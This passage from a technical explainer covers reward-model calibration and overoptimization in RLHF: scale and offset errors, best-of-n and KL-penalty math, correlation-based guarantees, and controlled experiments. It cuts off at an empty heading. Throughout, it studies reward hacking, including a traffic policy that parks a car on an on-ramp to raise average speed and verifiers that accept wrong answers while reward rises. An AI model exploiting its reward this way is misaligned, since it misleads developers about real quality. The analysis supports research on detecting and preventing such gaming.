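Multiplying all scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because exp(cf/β) = exp(f/(β/c)). The reward model with the wrong spread doubles every gap, so raising β from 1 to 2 restores the 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent of the first row. A scale error that is the same for all prompts is therefore equivalent to a wrong setting of β. Developers usually tune β anyway, and some adjust it during training to keep the KL near a target, which corrects the scale error without measuring it.

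The wrong spread also gives the highest gold reward in the table, because the policy moved twice as far from the base policy. Whether that policy is better overall depends on how heavily drift should be penalized. If β = 1 is the right penalty weight, the policy trained on the gold reward scores 2.49 − 0.44 = 2.05 after the penalty, compared with 1.91 for the wrong spread and 1.65 for the wrong order.

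Without a KL penalty, a wider spread of scores makes every update larger, as a higher learning rate would, so it can change how quickly the policy learns. The original form of GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

### When offset and scale do matter

These results assume that the objective contains only the unaltered score and the KL penalty, and that the score's scale is off by the same factor on every prompt. Several common practices break these assumptions.

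If the scale differs between prompts, no single β can correct it. Suppose the reward model spaces its scores twice as far apart as it should for arithmetic answers and half as far apart as it should for poems. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.05 on arithmetic and 0.2 on poems, so the policy drifts too far on arithmetic and learns too little about poetry.

When several rewards are added, their relative scales matter. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 1 and 2.5. B has the higher total, 3.5 against 3. If the helpfulness model's scores were twice as large, A would have the higher total, 6 against 4.5. An error in one reward's scale can therefore change which answer ranks higher, and changing β cannot undo this. An offset in either reward still cancels.

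Clipping limits scores to a fixed range. With a limit of 5, scores of 6 and 8 both become 5, so the reward no longer favors the better answer. A large enough offset can push the scores of ordinary answers over the limit, and clipping then erases the differences between them.

A fixed threshold has a similar effect. If a developer trains only on answers that score at least 3, answer A is the only one that passes under the gold reward, but A, B and C all pass under the reward model with the wrong level. Some developers also give unfinished answers a fixed score, such as −1. This is a penalty if finished answers average 1.5, but a bonus if an offset has lowered their average to −3.

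### Best-of-n when scores are normal

The exact solution doesn't show how much gold reward a policy gains for a given correlation. That calculation is possible if, as in the formula for ranking accuracy, scores and gold rewards are jointly normal among the base policy's answers to a prompt. The expected gold reward of an answer then rises in a straight line with its score:

expected g = mean g + r (s_g / s_f)(f − mean f)

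Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for sixteen and 3.24 for a thousand. The highest of n scores lies on average s_f m_n above the mean. Putting this into the straight line gives

gain in score = s_f m_n

gain in gold reward = r s_g m_n

growth of the gap between them = (s_f − r s_g) m_n

The gain in gold reward depends on the correlation but not on the spread of the scores. The spread determines how much more the score rises than the gold reward, through the factor s_f − r s_g. This factor is the square root of Murphy's scale term, with a positive sign when the scores are too wide and a negative sign when they are too narrow.

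Consider again models A and B, whose squared errors were 2.05 and 0.75. With best-of-16, they give these results.

| | Gain in score | Gain in gold reward | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.53 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

Model A selects much better answers than model B, even though its squared error is almost three times as large. But a developer who saw model A's average score rise by 3.53 would overestimate the improvement by a factor of 2.5. With model B, the rise in score would be accurate.

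A growing gap is therefore not evidence of overoptimization by itself. It can come entirely from scale error while the gold reward keeps rising.

### Training when scores are normal

A KL penalty leads to almost the same result. Multiplying a normal distribution of scores by exp(f/β) moves its mean up by s_f²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence of this shift is s_f²/(2β²). If K is the KL that the developer allows, the shift in score is s_f √(2K), and the straight line turns this into

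gain in gold reward = r s_g √(2K)

The spread of the scores again has no effect other than to determine which β leads to a given K. Comparing reward models at the same β can therefore be misleading, as with models A and B.

| | Model A | Model A, recalibrated | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at β = 1 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Gain in score at β = 1 | 4.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gain in gold reward at β = 1 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
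| Gain in gold reward at a KL of 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Recalibrating model A makes no difference to its benefit when policies are compared at equal KL. At β = 1, recalibration appears to cut the benefit by more than half only because the recalibrated scores move the policy less.

Recalibration does help if β is fixed in advance and represents the real cost of drifting from the base policy. Subtracting β × KL from the gain in gold reward gives

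net gain = [(r s_g)² − (s_f − r s_g)²] / (2β)

Murphy's scale term is subtracted in full from the gain here. For model A at β = 1, the net gain is 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40, so the developer would have done better to keep the base policy. Recalibrating model A raises its net gain to 0.32. Model B's net gain is 0.125.

The spread r s_g is also the best choice for dividing a KL budget among prompts. The KL on each prompt grows with the square of the spread in its scores, and for a fixed budget, the total gain in gold reward is highest when the spread on every prompt is the same multiple of r s_g. Suppose r and s_g don't vary across prompts, but the spread is twice r s_g on half of the prompts and half of r s_g on the rest. The policy then gains 14 percent less gold reward than it could have for the same average KL.

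### The ceiling on improvement

Even a perfect reward model cannot raise the gold reward by more than s_g √(2K) in the normal case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof, which they use as a step toward a law about the amount of preference data. It starts from a general inequality. For any quantity h,

average of h under the policy ≤ KL + log(average of e^h under the base policy)

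Let h be t (g − mean g), where t is any positive number. For a normal gold reward, the last term equals t² s_g²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain in gold reward ≤ K/t + t s_g²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/s_g, where it equals s_g √(2K). Training on a reward model with correlation r therefore achieves a fraction r of the most any training method could achieve at that KL.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same ceiling for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues had found in experiments that scores rise roughly with the square root of KL. Mroueh attributes this to the distribution of rewards under the base policy, which a better training algorithm cannot change.

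Best-of-n raises the score almost as much as the ideal policy at the same KL. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.8 and raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for the ideal policy. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(f/β). For scores within a fixed range, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that soft best-of-n converges to the ideal KL-penalized policy as n grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on the gain in true reward when an imperfect reward model is used to pick the answer.

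The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit. Mroueh shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and ties never occur. With few distinct answers, it can be far too high. If the base policy gives four answers equally often, the KL cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39, but the formula gives 5.9 for best-of-1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs cases where the true KL stays flat over long ranges of n and rises only when n is large enough for the draws to include a rare, high-scoring answer.

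### Why the gold reward can still fall

In the normal case, as long as r is positive, the gold reward keeps rising however hard the policy optimizes, because both r s_g m_n and r s_g √(2K) keep rising. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments, so the cause must be something that correlation, spread and offset, measured on the base policy's answers, do not capture.

Adding rare spam to the normal case can make best-of-n harmful while barely changing the correlation. Suppose scores and gold rewards both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, except that one answer in a thousand is spam with a score of 5 and a gold reward of −3. The spam lowers the overall correlation only to 0.77. Best-of-16 rarely samples the spam and gains 1.34 points of gold reward, compared with 1.41 without it. But best-of-1,000 returns spam 63 percent of the time, and the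 average gold reward falls to 0.94 below the base policy's. The normal formula with r = 0.77 predicts a gain of 2.5.

An audit of 1,600 answers would probably include only one or two pieces of spam. The measured correlation would be about right but would still not reveal the problem.

### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask how much improvement can be guaranteed when an imperfect reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's answers. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on an imperfect reward gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a policy controls a few cars in simulated traffic, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speed goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but the trained policy parked a car on the on-ramp, which let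 highway traffic flow freely and trapped the cars behind it.

Their guarantee uses a different measure of how far the policy has moved, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average over the policy's answers of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), minus 1

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio. An answer that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average. Chi-squared therefore penalizes a policy much more heavily than KL does for shifting toward answers that the base policy almost never gives.

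Let d be the rise in the average score, in standard deviations of the base policy's scores. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in gold reward / s_g ≥ (1/r) × (d − √((1 − r²) χ²))

In the proof, the standardized score is written as r times the standardized gold reward, plus a remainder. On the base policy's answers, the remainder has variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the rise in score can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from the gold reward.

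Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound. They look for the worst gold reward that is consistent with the measured correlation, and obtain

gain in gold reward / s_g ≥ r d − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − d²)

This time the gold reward is split into r times the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score. Raising the average score by d uses d² of the chi-squared divergence, which leaves only χ² − d² to shift the remainder. Liu and colleagues solve for the worst case exactly, so the correlation and chi-squared alone can't give a better guarantee.

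The table shows both guarantees for the ideal KL-penalized policy, assuming normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Rise in score (d) | KL | χ² | Gain if jointly normal | Guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.80 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
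| 1.5 | 1.125 | 8.49 | 1.20 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 1.60 | −2.99 | −2.63 |

Even with a high correlation of 0.8, the tighter guarantee turns negative at a KL of about 0.9. A negative guarantee means that the gold reward could fall, not that it will. The correlation can no longer rule out a fall because the policy now depends on answers that were too rare to affect the correlation.

Two policies with equal KL can carry different risks. Best-of-n keeps a positive guarantee at higher KL than the ideal KL-penalized policy does. It cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as under the starting policy, and Mroueh shows that its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.3 for best-of-16. With r = 0.8, the tighter guarantee for best-of-16 is +0.19, even though its KL of 1.8 is higher than that of the ideal KL-penalized policy whose guarantee is −0.30.

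The guarantee depends on discrimination alone once scores are expressed in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if the squared error is at most ε times the variance of the gold reward, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. Murphy's identity gives a stronger bound, r ≥ √(1 − ε), for any ε below 1. An error of 0.36 times the variance therefore ensures a correlation of at least 0.8, compared with 0.64 under the first bound. A high correlation does not ensure a low error, as model A shows by having both a high correlation and a large error.

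### Testing the guarantee's penalty in RLHF

The guarantee suggests replacing the KL penalty with λ√χ², where λ = s_f √(1 − r²). A less accurate reward model needs a stronger penalty relative to the spread of its scores. The factor s_f scales the penalty in proportion to the scores, so a scale error no longer changes the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty in a small RLHF experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the reward model had 70 million. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward. They trained five policies for each penalty strength, and the table gives the median result at the best strength.

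| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty made the policy much worse than the base policy, while training with either penalty made it slightly better. The two penalties had similar medians, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. When a language model compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's, each of the five chi-squared policies won between 52 and 54 percent of the time. One of the five KL policies had collapsed and won only 12 percent. The strength of the chi-squared penalty was also easier to set. Five of the nine strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried gave a median above the base policy's, compared with two of nine for KL.

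This supports using chi-squared as a penalty more than it supports the formula for the penalty's strength. The best strength was about a thousandth of the standard deviation of the scores, far below s_f √(1 − r²) for any plausible correlation. Part of the gap may be because the training code penalized chi-squared itself, not its square root. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength using the gold reward, which a developer would not have in a real training run.

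Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst gold reward consistent with a chosen r. They tested several values of r and picked the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. In the same type of experiment, their policy had a better worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' policy and remained competitive on the actual gold reward. Using a group of reward models instead of one improved the actual gold reward only slightly over the base policy's. The method still needs a realistic value of r, and it offers no protection for answers the base policy never gives.

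### Extreme scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a case where even a very strict KL limit fails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as the gold reward plus an error and ask how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is often given as an example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

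If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL from the base policy. It behaves like the base policy almost all the time and, very rarely, gives an answer with an enormous score. For example, if a base policy's answer scores above t with probability 1/t³, a policy that gives such answers with probability 5/t gains more than 5 points on average. For t = 1,000, this happens in one answer out of 200, and the KL is 0.07. For t = 1,000,000, the KL is only 0.00014. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 5 points would require a KL of 12.5.

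If the enormous scores are errors, the gold reward hardly changes, since nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before. Such a policy is possible, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise the KL as well, which may let the gold reward improve.

Making the scores bounded or light-tailed would prevent the problem. Recalibration can therefore help training here, but only if it uses a curve that flattens extreme scores, because multiplying the scores by a constant leaves their tails heavy. Flattening does harm when the true rewards really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would stop accounting for huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

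Two open reward models have been tested for heavy tails. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. Results on random strings of tokens were less clear. A search also found strings with unusually high scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist.

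Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, at least if their reward models resembled these two. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. They suspect that independence is the assumption that fails in practice.

Independence requires the error's whole distribution, not just its average, to be the same at every level of quality. Suppose gold rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1 receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2, while all others receive accurate scores. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but its spread varies. The average gold reward is 0.56 among answers that score above 0 and 0.74 among those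 above 1, but it falls to 0.57 above 2 and 0.34 above 3. Most of the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers are much rarer.

At an extremely high threshold, the average is 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck to pass the threshold. Kwa and colleagues, who use this example, put the average at 0. Either way, the gold reward stops growing with the score, and at intermediate thresholds it falls.

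### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

If a reward model's errors vary with answer quality, it matters where they occur. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by keeping the distribution of scores fixed and changing only which answers receive which scores. Gold rewards and scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average gold reward equals the chance of beating a random answer from the base policy. The KL then depends only on β, not on how the answers are ranked. An answer with score u receives a weight proportional to exp(u/β), so at β = 0.1 the top tenth of scores receives 63 percent of the policy's probability and the bottom half receives less than 1 percent.

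Their formula shows that two reward models can have identical errors in all three components of Murphy's identity and still lead to very different policies. Suppose one model ranks the better half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the worse half, while another does the opposite. Both have a correlation of 0.75 with the gold reward, a ranking accuracy of 75 percent, the same spread and no offset.

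| KL | Correct order | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the worse half does almost no harm after the earliest stage of training, but reversing the better half causes overoptimization. The gold reward rises slightly, then falls back toward 0.5, the base policy's level.

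Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking a small top share of answers correctly is nearly sufficient, though how small depends on how far training goes. If a reward model orders only the top 10 percent correctly and reverses the order of the rest, the average gold reward is 0.64 at a KL of 1.3, compared with a possible 0.90. At a KL of 2.9, it is 0.97, compared with a possible 0.98. The calculation assumes that each level of quality always receives the same score, so it leaves out random errors.

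An audit of a reward model should include extra answers from the top of the model's ranking, because a random sample contains few of them. For example, a developer could draw 200 answers to each prompt, have people rate the ten with the highest scores and ten of the others, and compute the correlation between ratings and scores separately for each group.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy at the top in practice. GPT-4.1 wrote a grading rubric for each prompt, and in some versions it refined the rubric by looking for differences between strong answers from other models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rubric scores. GPT-4.1 also judged how often the trained policies' answers beat those of a stronger model of the same size.

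| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

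Excellent answers helped more than good ones in all three fields, as the theory predicts. The refined rubrics also delayed overoptimization when training ran longer. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the win rates partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. This problem affects the health policies' scores on HealthBench less, because that test uses grading criteria from experts. Those scores rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of accuracy at the top from that of better rubrics in general, because excellent answers may also have given GPT-4.1 facts and criteria that improve the grading of weaker answers.

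## Controlled experiments with a simulated human judge

The correlation on the base policy's answers cannot predict when the gold reward will stop rising. Most controlled experiments on this question use a simulated judge, a strong reward model that labels the training data for a weaker one and also supplies the gold reward. Experimenters optimize against the weaker model's scores and track how fast the gold reward rises at first and whether it falls later. A reward model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

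### Formulas for the rise and the fall

The design goes back to Gao and colleagues, whose gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. It always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

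gain in gold reward with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gain in gold reward with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. The gold reward rises faster at first when α is larger, and falls earlier and more steeply when β is larger. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25 and returns to zero when the KL is 25. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to a KL of 25. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reward formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold at the very start of training.

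"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well.

When scores and gold rewards are jointly normal, the gain in gold reward is r s_g √(2K), which is linear in d, so α is √2 r s_g and β is zero. α therefore reflects discrimination on the base policy's answers, and β reflects what the correlation misses. Gao and colleagues interpret the constants similarly. If a score is a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, half of any rise in the score is noise, but the gold reward never falls. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

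Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods. With reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size. Size therefore had little effect on the early gain at a given KL, but it greatly affected how far the policy could go before the gold reward fell.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between score and gold reward was also nearly the same.

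Reinforcement learning needed a far higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also fell later, at a higher KL. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

They also used the second formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during training. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold reward rises by β d log k. This gain does not depend on α, so it comes entirely from delaying the fall. They did not test the estimate, which assumes the same α and β in every round.

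### The KL penalty works like stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the reward model's own score at a given KL, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

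Scaling up all scores has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so the result suggests that an error in overall scale changes how far a policy moves along the curve but not the curve itself.

The scores in this experiment did have an error in scale. The size of the gap between two rewards can be inferred from comparisons only if labelers sometimes make mistakes, and these labels had none. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale only after the runs, by rescaling each model's scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. They expected the delay to make little difference, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and Adam, which updated the policy, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients. The gold reward rose and fell in these runs for reasons other than overall scale.

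### How the peak grows with preference data

Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

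In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the best gold reward that M comparisons can support:

peak gain in gold reward ≈ a + b √(log M)

The reasoning starts from the number of answers that the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, at least in a simplified model where the gold rewards of different answers are independent. The most a policy can do is find the best of those 2M answers. If gold rewards are normal, the best of 2M draws lies at most s_g √(2 log 2M) above the average. The full result also allows for the fact that only a fraction p of the answers are relevant to a given prompt, and it includes the limit set by KL:

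gain in gold reward ≤ s_g √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The useful amount of KL therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget larger by about ln 10, or 2.3.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest had 2 prompts and the largest had 1,000. The improvement with larger datasets therefore comes from a wider range of prompts as well as from more labels. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n achieved the highest gold reward.

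For the smallest reward model, the new formula fit peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992. Assuming that peak gold reward grows in proportion to √M gave an R² of 0.803, and assuming that it grows in proportion to M gave 0.571. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, the new formula's R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. A formula with plain log M had an R² of 0.990 in the first test, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the smallest model learned from noisy labels. The square root had a clear advantage only for the two larger models with noiseless labels. Returns diminish quickly under both formulas. As the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) grows only from 2.53 to 3.55.

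Since recalibration cannot change which answer best-of-n picks, the benefit of more data must come from better discrimination. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the sampled answers in proportion to exp(score/β), as the ideal KL-penalized policy does, and got almost the same fits. They tried many values of β for each reward model in that test, which removes any error in overall scale, but differences in scale between prompts could still have had an effect. They did not train a policy, so the formula describes the best available peak, not how fast training would approach it.

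### Why low reward variance slows training

The speed of training is the subject of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They begin with a theorem about reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy itself produces. To raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount, policy gradient training needs a time of at least

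constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the length of the answers, the KL penalty and the policy's network. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time becomes 4.6 times as long. This minimum applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's score.

Each answer moves the policy in proportion to its advantage. If all the answers the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient can't suddenly grow, because its rate of change is small when the variance is low.

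Ranking accuracy doesn't prevent this. A reward model could order every answer correctly while giving all the likely ones scores between 0 and 0.001. A second theorem compares such a model with a very inaccurate one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and a reward model scores one excellent answer 1 and all the others near 0, in reverse order of quality. It orders only 999 of 499,500 pairs correctly (0.2 percent), but training with it can still lead the policy to give the excellent answer. The time this takes has an upper bound, which is higher the more rarely the base policy gives that answer. With the accurate model, training can take arbitrarily long. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

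A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives a high score to only one answer creates high variance for a policy that gives this answer fairly often, but close to zero variance for a policy that almost never does. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Seven rewards for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested these results on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the training prompts had pairs of answers from the policy itself. The other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

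A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly. A policy was also trained directly on the gold reward.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
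| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunk gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, even the unaltered gold reward was a slower teacher than a learned reward model. (An epoch here covered half of the training prompts.)

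After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The highest correlation, 0.940, was with the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers.

A combined measure makes sense in theory, because in the normal case with a fixed β, the gain in gold reward is r s_f s_g / β, which depends on both the correlation and the spread of the scores. But this formula doesn't explain why training on the gold reward was slow at first. Converting accuracy to correlation with the normal formula gives r s_f = 0.48 × 0.79 = 0.38 for the first reward model in the table and 1 × 0.51 = 0.51 for the gold reward, so training on the gold reward should have raised gold reward faster.

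### How far the variance result reaches

These correlations come from only six reward models, excluding the unaltered gold reward. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation of 0.834 barely does, and it was lower each time Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller, 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in gold reward | Accuracy on policy's answers and gain in gold reward | Variance with accuracy, and gain in gold reward |
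|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B policy | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| 1B policy | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 1B policy, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1B policy, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 1B policy, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance was a good predictor of how fast the training reward rose, but a much weaker one of how fast the gold reward rose.

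The first experiment also cannot separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy among ordinary reward models. Across the five that Razin and colleagues trained, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999. The negative correlation between accuracy and gold gain therefore depends entirely on the artificial sixth model. That model shows that a policy can improve slowly when trained with an accurate reward model, but not how often this happens in practice.

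Overall scale does not explain the results either. Before training, Razin and colleagues normalized each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the pooled answers to all prompts. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern. They point out that scaling up rewards also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few answers.

Because this normalization sets each reward model's total variance to 1, the reward variance in the table is the share that lies within prompts. About 63 percent of the first model's variance was within prompts, compared with 26 percent of the gold reward's. The rest came from differences between prompts' average scores, which cancel in training. So after this kind of normalization, a reward model with large differences between prompts has smaller differences within prompts for the policy to learn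 from.

The shrunk gold reward has an error in scale that differs between prompts. It gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half of the prompts, and multiplying all its scores by one number would not correct the difference in scale. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as the original form of GRPO does, would largely correct it.

### High variance with poor ranking

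Razin and colleagues found the opposite combination in a second experiment, which used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, 65.4 percent compared with 90.9 percent for the best model, but the highest reward variance for every policy. Consistent with the theorem, it produced the largest rise in training reward. The gold reward did not rise as much, because the policy was learning to score well on an inaccurate reward model.

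The most accurate reward model was not always the best teacher, and which one came first depended on the policy.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. In the first experiment, which ran for six epochs, the gold reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward model than when it was trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes it fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but not on the policy's own answers tended to cause these falls. With accurate reward models, the policy also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL. This agrees with the normal case, in which the gain at equal KL depends on the correlation and not on the spread. High variance can speed up the early gain in gold reward if the ranking is good enough, but these experiments show no sign that it prevents the later fall.

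### When a rising reward hides a fall

With pass-or-fail rewards, one can state exactly when the average reward rises while quality falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a program that checks answers, accepts every correct one and also accepts some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of the policy's answers, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). This falls when

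p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Suppose the checker accepts 60 percent of answers at first, and 10 percent of those are wrong. Later it accepts 70 percent, and 25 percent of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 10 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54 to 52.5 percent.

Wrong answers that pass the check contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they become, the more training can reinforce them. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal this problem without further information about which answers are correct, because the rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A simulated judge supplies this information throughout training.

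### Planting a known bias

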